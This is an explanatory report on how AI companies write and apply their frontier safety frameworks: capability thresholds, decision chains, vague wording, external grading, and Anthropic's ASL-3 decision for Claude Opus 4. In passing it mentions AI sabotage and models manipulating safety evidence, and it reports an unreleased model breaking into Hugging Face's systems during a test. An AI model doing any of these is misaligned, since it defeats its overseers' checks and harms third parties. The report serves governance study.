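# How AI developers interpret their own safety frameworks, and what outside checks add

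## What is a frontier AI safety framework, and who applies it?

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out which dangerous abilities it will look for in its most advanced models and what it will do if it finds them. "Frontier" models are those at or near the limit of what AI can currently do. The best-known frameworks are the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; the Preparedness Framework from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and the Frontier Safety Framework from Google DeepMind.

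The idea of a frontier AI safety framework comes from METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, these frameworks are meant to keep the risks of building and releasing frontier models "at an acceptable level." Nobody has settled what that level is, as METR acknowledged in an earlier edition (2025).

OpenAI's framework covers "severe harm," which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems. Both companies handle lesser harms under other policies.

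### The if-then design

Most frameworks follow an "if-then" pattern. If a model gains a certain dangerous capability, the company must have certain protections in place before going further. The company names the capability, tests its models for it, adds safeguards if a model has it, and decides whether to proceed. Biological weapons are a useful example because all three companies cover them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives one of the more detailed versions.

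A capability threshold describes a level of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two for biology and chemistry. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it can give a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could provide. A model that only repeats what a search engine would have found that year does not count. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole process of engineering or synthesizing a threat without human help.

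Before deployment, OpenAI runs automated tests on every model that the framework covers. In biology, the tests include questions about acquiring sensitive information and troubleshooting laboratory work. These stand in for a direct test of the capability, which would mean helping a novice build a weapon. Staff therefore set in advance a score that suggests a model may have reached the threshold. If they want more evidence, they can order slower "deep dives," such as probing by human experts or laboratory studies.

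A model can also be more capable than it looks, for instance because its training makes it refuse dangerous questions. OpenAI's testers are supposed to use a version that almost never refuses, and to give it the best tools available. Drawing out the most a model can do is called elicitation. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound, because users may later find better techniques.

Developers "rule out" a capability threshold by showing that a model has not reached it. This requires a broader argument than low scores on a few tests, which do not prove that the capability is absent. In October 2024, Anthropic began requiring an affirmative case that its models were sufficiently far from its thresholds. A developer that cannot make such a case may apply the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

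**Requiring safeguards.** A safeguard is any measure meant to reduce the risk from a model. For a model at High in biology, OpenAI requires security controls, which make the model harder to steal, and protections against misuse, which might include training the model to refuse, monitoring requests, or limiting access to people the company trusts. For some capabilities, OpenAI also requires safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims or behaves in ways its developer did not intend. That risk can arise before any customer uses the model. The rules for cyberattack capabilities, for example, also cover large-scale internal deployment, meaning use within the company that built the model.

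Under its safety framework, OpenAI may not deploy a model rated High until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For a model rated Critical, safeguards must be in place during development too, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has worked out which safeguards would be good enough.

The other two companies use the same basic design with different wording. Anthropic's nearest equivalent to OpenAI's High threshold covers models that can significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Google DeepMind's threshold covers models that can help "low to medium resourced actors" in ways that add to the expected harm "at severe scale." The companies also track different dangers. OpenAI's framework covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself, while Google DeepMind's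 extends to models that can manipulate people on a large scale.

### From voluntary pledges to law

Anthropic published the first framework on September 19, 2023. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company summarized it as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. The original had a ladder of capability levels and, for each, a required set of protections called an AI Safety Level. Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put the protections in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research organization that studies AI governance. (Anthropic dropped the unconditional form of that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.)

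Governments were already asking for documents of this kind. In *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), the UK government encouraged companies to publish their safety policies before the international AI Safety Summit in Britain on November 1 and 2, 2023. OpenAI released its first Preparedness Framework on December 18, 2023. The framework set up a dedicated team and the Safety Advisory Group that still reviews OpenAI's models, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies. The version history in Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* begins in May 2024.

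The same year, companies made voluntary pledges in Seoul, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and more frameworks appeared in response. Meta, the Korean internet company Naver and the Emirati company G42 all had one by March 2025. METR later counted twelve, including the original three. All of them remain open to revision. By July 2026, Anthropic had published nine versions of its policy, and Google DeepMind was on its fourth.

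All of this was voluntary, but it gave lawmakers something to work from. GovAI describes company frameworks as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. Four measures matter most here:

- **California's SB 53**, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.
- **New York's RAISE Act** will require large developers to publish frameworks from January 1, 2027, as The Paypers (November 2026) explains in *New York RAISE Act*.
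- **Illinois SB 315** is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster (July 2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.
- **The EU Code of Practice** for general-purpose AI gives developers a way to show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act.

These laws have not replaced the companies' own documents. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices line up with the Californian and European rules. It stated that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Anthropic also keeps its legal compliance documents separate from the RSP. One still has to read the frameworks to find out who decides whether a model is safe enough.

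### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, centers the decision on a Risk Report, which assesses the overall risk from the company's models. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, with redactions, every three to six months. A system card is a separate document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards.

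Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft the report. Other staff then comment on it, looking especially for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for their views too. The draft and the comments go to the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. These two make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate, and on any development or deployment plans that depend on it.

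Only then do they have to send the decision, the report and the internal comments to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a governance body separate from the board. Ordinarily, the decision doesn't require either body's consent.

The one exception is for arguments about marginal risk, which is the risk that one developer's model adds to the risk already posed by other developers' models. For example, if a rival has released a dangerous model with few protections, Anthropic might argue that releasing a similar model would make the world only slightly more dangerous, even if the total danger is high. When such an argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the LTBT must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. Since April 2026, the LTBT has also had the power to request an outside review of any Risk Report.

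The RSO's job is unusually broad. The RSO approves decisions about models, receives reports that the company may have broken the policy, and makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application." The RSO and the CEO also propose changes to the policy, which the board must approve after consulting the LTBT.

### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of leaders from different parts of the company, advises on whether to deploy a model but does not make the final decision. Staff compile the test results into a Capabilities Report, and the SAG determines whether the model has crossed a threshold or whether it needs more evidence. If the model has crossed one, staff describe the planned protections in a Safeguards Report. The SAG can then recommend deployment, ask for further testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones.

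The SAG sends its recommendation to what OpenAI calls "OpenAI Leadership," meaning the CEO or a person the CEO designates. Leadership can accept or reject the advice and makes the final decision, including whether to tolerate any remaining risk. OpenAI states that Leadership can act without the SAG's participation and that the group cannot "filibuster." Leadership also appoints the SAG's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms.

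The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees this process. It can review decisions and demand information, and the board may reverse a decision or order a different course. Anthropic's RSP has no equivalent provision, though a company's board can generally overrule its executives anyway. Anthropic does, however, need its board's approval to amend the RSP, whereas at OpenAI the SAG makes a recommendation on proposed changes to the framework and leadership decides, as it would for a model.

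This chain comes from the April 2025 version and may not last. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the rewrite to two events. OpenAI had found that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. The old framework was still in use on September 3, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and classed it as its first model at the Critical level (*Safety overview*, 2026). Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework, still in progress, for documenting the safety of training runs.

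### Who decides at Google DeepMind

The equivalent chain of steps at Google DeepMind is harder to reconstruct, although the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, describes them in some detail. Before the first external release of a new frontier model, staff run "early warning evaluations" to see how close it is to a Critical Capability Level, the company's main type of capability threshold. If the model comes close enough to trigger an alert, they analyze the risk and draw up a response plan. If it has reached the threshold, they develop safeguards, assess the remaining risk, and write a safety case, a structured argument that this risk is acceptable.

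Google DeepMind can release the model only after "the appropriate governance function" has accepted that risk. The same condition applies to some high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research with a model that has reached one of the thresholds for AI research or misalignment. Google DeepMind does not identify the governance function. In the single paragraph on governance, the company says it has clearly defined responsibilities and escalation procedures but does not list any.

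Google DeepMind used to be more specific about who would approve its response plans. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), part of the nonprofit's regular grading of AI companies, version 2.0 of the framework named three bodies as examples: the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. Those councils may still do this work, but an outsider cannot tell from version 3.1. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a GovAI team member writing in a personal capacity welcomed other parts of the update but objected that it leaves open who can block a deployment and what happens when internal teams disagree.

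Other companies share Google DeepMind's problem. In its November 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute found one framework that left the decision to a "leadership team" of unclear membership and another with no identifiable oversight body. It found no published framework for three of the companies. By July 2026 the institute had fuller documents to assess, but in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) it still judged that company frameworks "have weak teeth" and sometimes lack clear decision authority.

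### The company as its own judge

Even where the chain of decision-making is clear, the people who interpret the rules work for the company that the rules are supposed to restrain. Anthropic's RSO is an employee. OpenAI's SAG is made up of company leaders, and the CEO or the CEO's designate appoints them and can overrule them. The boards and the LTBT are less involved in daily business, but they mostly see a decision after the executives have made it.

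Developers apply their own frameworks for practical reasons. A company's staff know its models best and can test them before anyone else has access. The science is also unsettled. Anthropic writes in the RSP that it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which protections will then be enough. Someone therefore has to use judgement, and the staff are already on hand to do so. But they work for a business that usually gains from releasing the model.

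Anthropic says it would probably be best for third parties to determine which safety arguments are adequate, because one actor's view of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's." For now, companies mostly decide this themselves. How far can a developer be trusted to interpret its own rules when the stricter reading would go against its interests?

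## Where do the written rules leave room for judgement?

How much a developer has to interpret its rules depends on their wording. Some clauses leave almost nothing to decide. For example, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and anyone can check whether it has. The clauses about whether a model is dangerous, and whether the protections around it are good enough, are harder to check because they use words such as "significantly," "sufficiently" and "strong," which staff have to interpret each time they apply them.

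The written rules leave room for judgement about what counts as a dangerous capability, whether the evidence shows that a model has it, whether the safeguards are adequate, what the rules cover and when they apply, and who settles doubts.

### How thresholds describe danger

Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons applies to a model that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training. Anthropic does not define how much help is significant. Careful readers could disagree about whether it includes raising a novice's chance of success from 1% to 2%, or cutting a year's work to nine months. Anthropic also doesn't specify a point of comparison, which could be a search engine or last year's chatbots. OpenAI's High threshold is a little more specific because it sets the tools of 2021 as the comparison, but it still depends on how readers interpret "meaningful."

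Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons shows that rules can be written more precisely. It covers models that can stand in for the scarce experts a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit, and footnotes define most of the terms. The weapon must be able to cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19. The team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programs. The experts number in the hundreds, and the baseline for comparison is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Staff still have to judge whether a model could "functionally substitute" for such an expert, but the definitions narrow that judgement considerably.

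Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* rates a model "High" risk if deploying it could "substantially contribute" to one of the attack scenarios that Meta has worked out with experts. It rates a model "Critical" if the danger would arise during development, or if deployment could "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta cannot reduce that risk in the planned release. Many tools can contribute substantially to the same attack, but a model no longer uniquely enables it once another tool, including a competitor's model, would also make it possible. The deployment test for "Critical" also makes the risk rating depend on a judgement about safeguards, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI assess safeguards in a later step.

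Meta attaches numbers to some of its thresholds. For two of its three cyberattack outcomes, testing starts with simple hacking puzzles, and the model gets ten tries at each. If its success rate stays below 75% in every category of puzzle, Meta rates it Moderate or lower. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it High and delays deployment until it has run harder tests, such as whether the model can carry out a complete attack on a realistic company network without setting off any of the standard alarms. These figures leave less room for judgement, but staff still choose the puzzles, and an easier or harder set would change which models reach 75%.

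### What counts as evidence

OpenAI staff set test scores in advance to help decide whether a model has reached a threshold, but the decision also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence," including how sound the test methods were. A high or low score on a flawed test therefore need not settle the question.

It also matters what the rules require when tests are inconclusive. If they require proof that a model is dangerous, it goes ahead without extra safeguards, but if they require proof that it is not, it gets them. OpenAI wrote its thresholds the first way, as descriptions of what a model can do, but sometimes applies them the second way. In August 2026, it tightened controls on Astra because it could not "rule out" the Critical level for cyberattacks, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

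Anthropic's current policy contains several standards of proof. The bar for its misalignment threshold is low, since it only has to be "plausible" that an AI system could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic promises to discuss in its Risk Reports whether it "believes" it has crossed a threshold, but doesn't specify how confident it must be. Once a threshold applies, the policy calls for a "strong argument" that the risk is under control. At least for misalignment, that argument may at first be "relatively simple" and rest mostly on what the model cannot yet do. But if AI systems automate research, Anthropic calls for "very high evidentiary standards," because the systems might by then be able to manipulate the evidence.

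### When safeguards are good enough

OpenAI's test for safeguards is whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. To minimize a risk is to make it as small as possible, but "sufficiently" implies stopping somewhere short of that, and OpenAI does not state where. AI Lab Watch's critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment."

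OpenAI's staff list the plausible ways a deployment could lead to severe harm and match each one to safeguards. For every safeguard, they choose a way to measure how well it works and set a level it must reach. They set these targets case by case. OpenAI has published examples, such as how quickly staff patch a newly discovered jailbreak (a trick for getting around a model's refusals), but it warns that they are not "a definitive checklist." The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) then weighs the results together with the model's capabilities and the risk that other companies' models already pose. A reader cannot learn from the framework what failure rate would lead the SAG to say no.

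Anthropic's standard for known biological and chemical weapons is a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. This leaves open how strong the argument must be and how large an increase counts as significant. The standard is also one of Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, which the company does not commit to following alone. Anthropic itself plans to keep protections at least as robust as its current ones, which it expects, but does not guarantee, will satisfy the recommendation. For future models, Anthropic has dropped the fixed lists of protections in earlier versions of the RSP because it found them "overly rigid."

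Meta again offers figures, at least as an illustration. Before Meta releases a model with dangerous biological capabilities, the system should refuse or safely answer at least 80% of the prompts in a test called BioTIER, and at least 40% when testers use typical methods of attack. A system that met this standard could still give unsafe answers to one prompt in five, or to three in five under attack. Meta says it may demand more when the risk is higher. Outsiders can object to these numbers more easily than to a word like "sufficiently."

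Meta's security rules are looser. The company promises to prevent theft and tampering of a Critical model as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable." The equivalent rule for High models, which are less dangerous, has no such qualification.

### Which models the rules cover, and when

A developer can also avoid a hard question by deciding that the rules do not apply yet. OpenAI's framework covers any deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards do not address. This includes every frontier model OpenAI plans to release. An AI agent used only inside the company is covered if it offers a "substantial increase" on what was possible before. Smaller or adjusted versions of a model that fell short of the High threshold ordinarily need no new safety measures, unless staff have reason to suspect a large jump in ability.

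OpenAI makes a similar judgement about whole categories of danger. It sets thresholds only for dangers that are plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Others may go on a list of "Research Categories," which OpenAI studies without setting High or Critical thresholds for them. Long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, is on that list, and its status was later disputed. A danger that nobody can measure yet may still be serious, although requiring measurability is understandable in a policy built on tests.

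Anthropic has a timing rule of this kind for models it uses internally. It must publish an analysis within 30 days of "determining" that such a model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models it has already analyzed publicly. Because the 30 days start when Anthropic reaches that conclusion, not when the model becomes able to pose those risks, slow deliberation would delay publication without breaking the rule.

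### Who settles a doubt

The frameworks mostly leave these questions to the company. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) interprets the policy. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which otherwise only advises, makes "the final determination" when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model.

Meta's framework leaves some room for interpretation about who can approve a model's deployment. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the model's risk level. One passage allows either of them to approve deployment, but another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval.

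One clause in Anthropic's policy gives doubters more weight. A Risk Report counts as "significantly redacted," which can trigger an outside review, if the RSO, the CEO, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust judges that it is. On a natural reading, any one of them is enough, whereas most other doubts go to the RSO or the CEO. Anthropic must publish any change to the policy's text, with a record of the differences, but the policy doesn't require the same for new interpretations of existing text, which can therefore attract less notice.

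### What does it mean to double the rate of progress?

Much can depend on one phrase in Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if AI progress speeds up dramatically, probably because of automated research. It defines a dramatic speed-up as a doubling of the rate of progress.

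Gains in AI multiply from year to year, so doubling the rate of progress squares the yearly gain rather than doubling it. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year train models with 3 times as much computing power, and better methods make each unit of computing power go 3 times as far. The combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Doubling the rate fits two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

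A yearly gain of 18-fold, twice the usual 9-fold, would fall far short of two normal years of progress, which would be an 81-fold gain. The number of normal years in a yearly gain *G* is log *G* divided by log 9, which gives 2 for 81 and only about 1.3 for 18.

Doubling researchers' productivity is different again, because their work mainly improves methods, while growth in computing power also depends on money, chips and electricity. The figures below extend Anthropic's example by keeping computing power growing at its normal pace and changing only how fast methods improve.

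| Pace of improvement in methods | Gain from computing power | Gain from methods | Combined gain | Normal years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3× | 3× | 9× | 1 |
| 1.5 times normal | 3× | 5.2× | 15.6× | 1.25 |
| 2 times normal | 3× | 9× | 27× | 1.5 |
| 3 times normal | 3× | 27× | 81× | 2 |

If researchers became twice as productive and methods improved twice as fast as a result, the gain over the year would be 27-fold, well below 81-fold. Even that may be optimistic, because researchers need computing power for their experiments and may run out of easy improvements. As Anthropic points out, doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

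Version 3.0 of the RSP, from February 2026, described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year." In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that readers could take this to mean either a doubled rate of overall progress or doubled productivity among researchers. Version 3.1, five weeks later, specified overall progress, which is the harder condition to meet on the assumptions in the table. A model that brought about the 27-fold year would have crossed the threshold only if it were read as researcher productivity.

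Anthropic describes the change in its update log as minor and not significantly altering the policy's substance. In the policy's own changelog, it acknowledges "some substantive changes," which it says were made to match what it had intended. Both descriptions may be fair, but outsiders cannot check what the company originally intended.

In July, Anthropic also decided, in version 3.4, that AI doubling the rate of progress would not count if it only made up for a slowdown elsewhere. Suppose other sources of progress dry up, so that a year without AI tools would bring only a 3-fold gain, and AI tools raise it back to 9-fold. AI has then doubled the rate compared with what it would have been, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic wants the threshold to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, which it admits "has proven difficult to operationalize."

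Staff must still decide whether it is "plausible" that automation accounts for a substantial part of any doubling they see or expect. One of OpenAI's tests for Critical self-improvement is instead whether models advance by a generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months.

### Grading twelve frameworks

Anthropic's policy is far from the vaguest of these documents. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the frameworks of twelve companies for SaferAI, an organization that assesses how AI developers manage risk. They used 65 criteria, weighted by importance and adapted from risk management in fields such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The criteria fall into four equal parts: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them (with safeguards, for example) and governing the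 whole process. The researchers scored every company on each criterion from 0 to 100%, and gave "we may consider" a lower score than "we will."

The table gives the results for four of the companies and the median for all twelve. The last row shows a hypothetical framework that combines the best clause from any company on each criterion.

| | Overall | Identifying risks | Analyzing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
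|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% |
| Median of twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best clauses combined | 51% | 47% | 28% | 54% | 75% |

The lowest overall score was 8%, for the Canadian company Cohere. A typical company could nearly triple its score by copying clauses its competitors have already published, especially on governance, where other industries have long-established models such as risk committees and internal audits. Analyzing risks is harder. Even the best clauses combined score only 28%, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that the necessary methods may not exist yet.

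In several of the areas where the frameworks score lowest, judgement fills a gap in the text. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate, and none scored above 10% on looking for kinds of danger it has not already listed. The median score for measures against losing control of an AI system was 6%, because companies tend to describe research they hope to do instead of protections they will apply.

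A few words can make a large difference to how much room a rule leaves for judgement. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of AI research as an example of dangerous acceleration. Version 3.0 referred only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates."

A low score does not mean that a company is unusually careless, because Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a demanding standard, taken from industries that have had decades to develop their practices. They also graded what companies have written, not what they do, so a company can score better than it deserves by making promises it doesn't keep. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, promised in its framework to share test results, then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual document for reporting them. A careful company that publishes little would score worse than it deserves.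 This may help explain why Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind, while the Future of Life Institute, which considers a wider range of evidence, ranks Google DeepMind above Meta.

The researchers also did not assess whether a promised process would work, so a company could earn a good mark for defining a threshold that is too high to catch anything. For 24 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five leading developers. Such companies may find it easier to make promises because they are under less pressure to keep them. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The grades also predate the 2026 rewrites at Anthropic and Meta. For example, the study found no company with meaningful numerical targets for safeguards against misuse, but Meta has since published its BioTIER figures. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and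 Test Our Most Advanced AI* introduced its new framework in April 2026.

### Should the rules leave less to judgement?

The best evidence in favor of discretion comes from Anthropic's first year with a stricter policy. The 2023 version of the RSP required new tests every three months and fixed details such as how much computing power testers should spend on drawing out a model's abilities. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and reported four shortfalls:

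- It had finished its latest tests three days late, because staff were improving their methods.
- It had replaced the policy's placeholder tasks for testing autonomy with ones it considered better, although the policy arguably required an amendment first.
- It had not designed the tests in one area to provide the required safety margin for future growth in its models, because nobody could predict that margin with confidence.
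- It had left some basic elicitation techniques out of some tests.

In the first three cases, following the policy exactly would have meant rushed tests, weaker tests, or false precision. Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexibility and a better way to track compliance. It also stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, because it no longer believed that this ability called for them at the level first chosen.

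Rules written in advance can lock in mistakes. OpenAI's 2023 framework, for example, called for judging safeguards by rerunning the capability tests on the model with those safeguards in place. By 2025 the company considered that approach "flawed" and switched to testing each safeguard separately.

Still, this evidence comes from the companies themselves, and Anthropic itself judged that its lapses posed "minimal risk." The fourth lapse also differs from the others, because rigid rules did not cause Anthropic to skip basic techniques and more flexible rules would not have excused it. And Anthropic could count its lapses only because the old policy set specific requirements.

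A more basic criticism comes from *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, but the paper gives the writers' own views, not the institute's. It reviews five frameworks, including Anthropic's from March 2025 and OpenAI's from 2023. Its main complaint is that developers write as if what they have measured were the same as what is true. Google DeepMind, for example, described safeguards for "models reaching" a threshold, when it could only mean models it had *assessed* as reaching one. A model that crosses the threshold unnoticed gets no extra protection.

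Collman and colleagues likewise argue that a developer can guard against every threat on its list and still face a large total risk from threats nobody thought of. They want companies to estimate that total, including the unknown part, as well as the chance that tests miss a dangerous ability, the reliability of the safeguards and how much remaining risk they are willing to accept.

For comparison, they point to older industries. Oil companies formally document known risks, and management must either sign off on each one or have a plan to reduce it. When something goes wrong, investigators try to identify risks that were previously unknown. NASA frequently publishes both the estimated probability of a catastrophic failure and the level at which it would stop. None of the five AI frameworks had a process for producing such probabilities.

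Collman and colleagues want developers to publish a risk estimate, even though it may be a guess, so that other people can dispute it. Engineers who estimate the risk from a reactor or a rocket can draw on decades of failures and tests of individual parts, and AI developers have nothing comparable. Collman and colleagues expect an honest estimate to be alarmingly high, but their argument for publishing one does not depend on that.

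Anthropic's policy now requires its Risk Reports to explain why the benefits justify the overall risk. The company says these reports "quantify risk," but the policy does not require a probability or set a maximum level of risk.

The case for discretion is much stronger for choosing tests than for setting risk limits. Tests for dangerous abilities go out of date quickly, so it makes sense to let staff choose and replace them. But a company can say how much risk it would accept even before it can measure that risk. Without a stated limit, as Stelling and colleagues point out, the company sets one implicitly through the safeguards it chooses, and outsiders cannot easily tell when that limit loosens. OpenAI has put figures on severe harm, but it has not said what probability of such harm would be too high.

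## How do staff decide whether a model has crossed a threshold?

Anthropic publishes enough about its decisions for outsiders to follow several of them from the first tests to the final sign-off. Between May 2025 and November 2026, test results often did not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, so staff also relied on expert opinion and their own impressions of the model.

### From test results to a verdict

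Testing starts before a model is finished. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, staff tested several "snapshots," copies of the model saved at different points in training. Some were "helpful-only" versions, without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Different snapshots did best in different areas, so staff counted the highest score any of them achieved.

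Most of the tests are meant to rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. They are easier than the dangerous task itself, so a model that fails them presumably cannot do that task. If a model passes, staff need better evidence, because passing does not prove that the model is dangerous. Tests that can show a model has crossed a threshold are harder to run, because they usually involve human participants. A few tests serve both purposes. On two long virology tasks, for example, a score below 50% helps rule out Anthropic's lower biology threshold, and a score above 80% suggests that the model has crossed it. If the score is in between, staff need to do more testing.

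Some of the most direct evidence comes from uplift trials, in which one group of people attempts a task with the model's help and another without it. As of mid-2025, Anthropic was the only one of the seven developers covered by the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) that had reported such a trial.

Scores also depend on elicitation, including the "scaffold," the software that gives a model tools and organizes its work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a test in which the model had to make a piece of code run faster. It achieved a 190-fold speedup with the standard scaffold and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need about 8 hours to reach 200-fold and about 40 hours to reach 300-fold, so changing the scaffold raised the model's apparent ability from about a day of expert work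 to more than a working week.

Staff have sometimes fallen short on elicitation. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had left basic techniques out of some tests, including having the model reason step by step and taking the best of several attempts. It also reported three other shortfalls in which staff, only a year into the policy, had decided for themselves how to handle unclear or impractical rules.

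After testing, the responsible staff at Anthropic write a report on the model's capabilities. A separate team, called Alignment Stress Testing, critiques the report, and then the Responsible Scaling Officer and the CEO decide. For Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Anthropic also consulted outside experts on the final results. Like OpenAI, Anthropic does not treat test scores as decisive, and says that reaching the mark set for a particular test "does not automatically determine" that the model has crossed the capability threshold.

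### Claude Opus 4 and the lower biology threshold

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the policy's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), with stronger protections than any of its earlier models had needed. ASL-3 protections were meant for models that reached the lower biology threshold, defined as significant help for people with basic technical training. At the time, that threshold also covered radiological and nuclear weapons.

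Anthropic staff had concluded that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need ASL-3 protections, but they saw improvement on biology tasks. After its launch, they decided to apply the protections to their next most advanced model, even if they had not yet shown that it needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company wanted the protections ready before they became necessary and expected to need practice in running them.

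The results for Opus 4 were mixed. In the main uplift trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the other could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The group without Claude averaged 25% and the group with Claude averaged 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times. The table compares this and other results with the marks Anthropic used to interpret them.

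| Test | Mark | Result for Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon-planning trial | Up to 2.8× is acceptable; 5× or more is a significant added risk | 2.53× |
| First virology task | Below 50% rules the threshold out; above 80% suggests the model has crossed it | 83% |
| Second virology task | Same as above | 72% |
| Questions about biological weapons | Matches or beats experts on more than 80% | 52% (17 of 33) |
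| Evading the checks run by DNA suppliers | A complete, workable design that gets past several screening methods | Not achieved |

Judged by the weapon-planning trial alone, Opus 4 was within the acceptable limit, and every participant's plan contained critical failures. But staff decided that the result was too close to the limit to rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. That was sensible for such a small trial. If the group without Claude had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the uplift would have been about 2.9 times, which is over the limit. Biosecurity specialists who questioned the model also saw substantially more risk in some parts of the process, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried.

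The policy already required staff to show that a model was far enough below the threshold, so they did not have to prove that Opus 4 was dangerous. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said the company was not certain that the model posed a severe bioweapons risk but had not ruled it out.

Anthropic also said in *Activating ASL3 protections* that it might remove or adjust the protections if further study showed that the model had not crossed the threshold. In the meantime, the protections had some drawbacks. The main new safeguard was a set of "classifiers," AI models that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of dangerous material. These use extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate requests.

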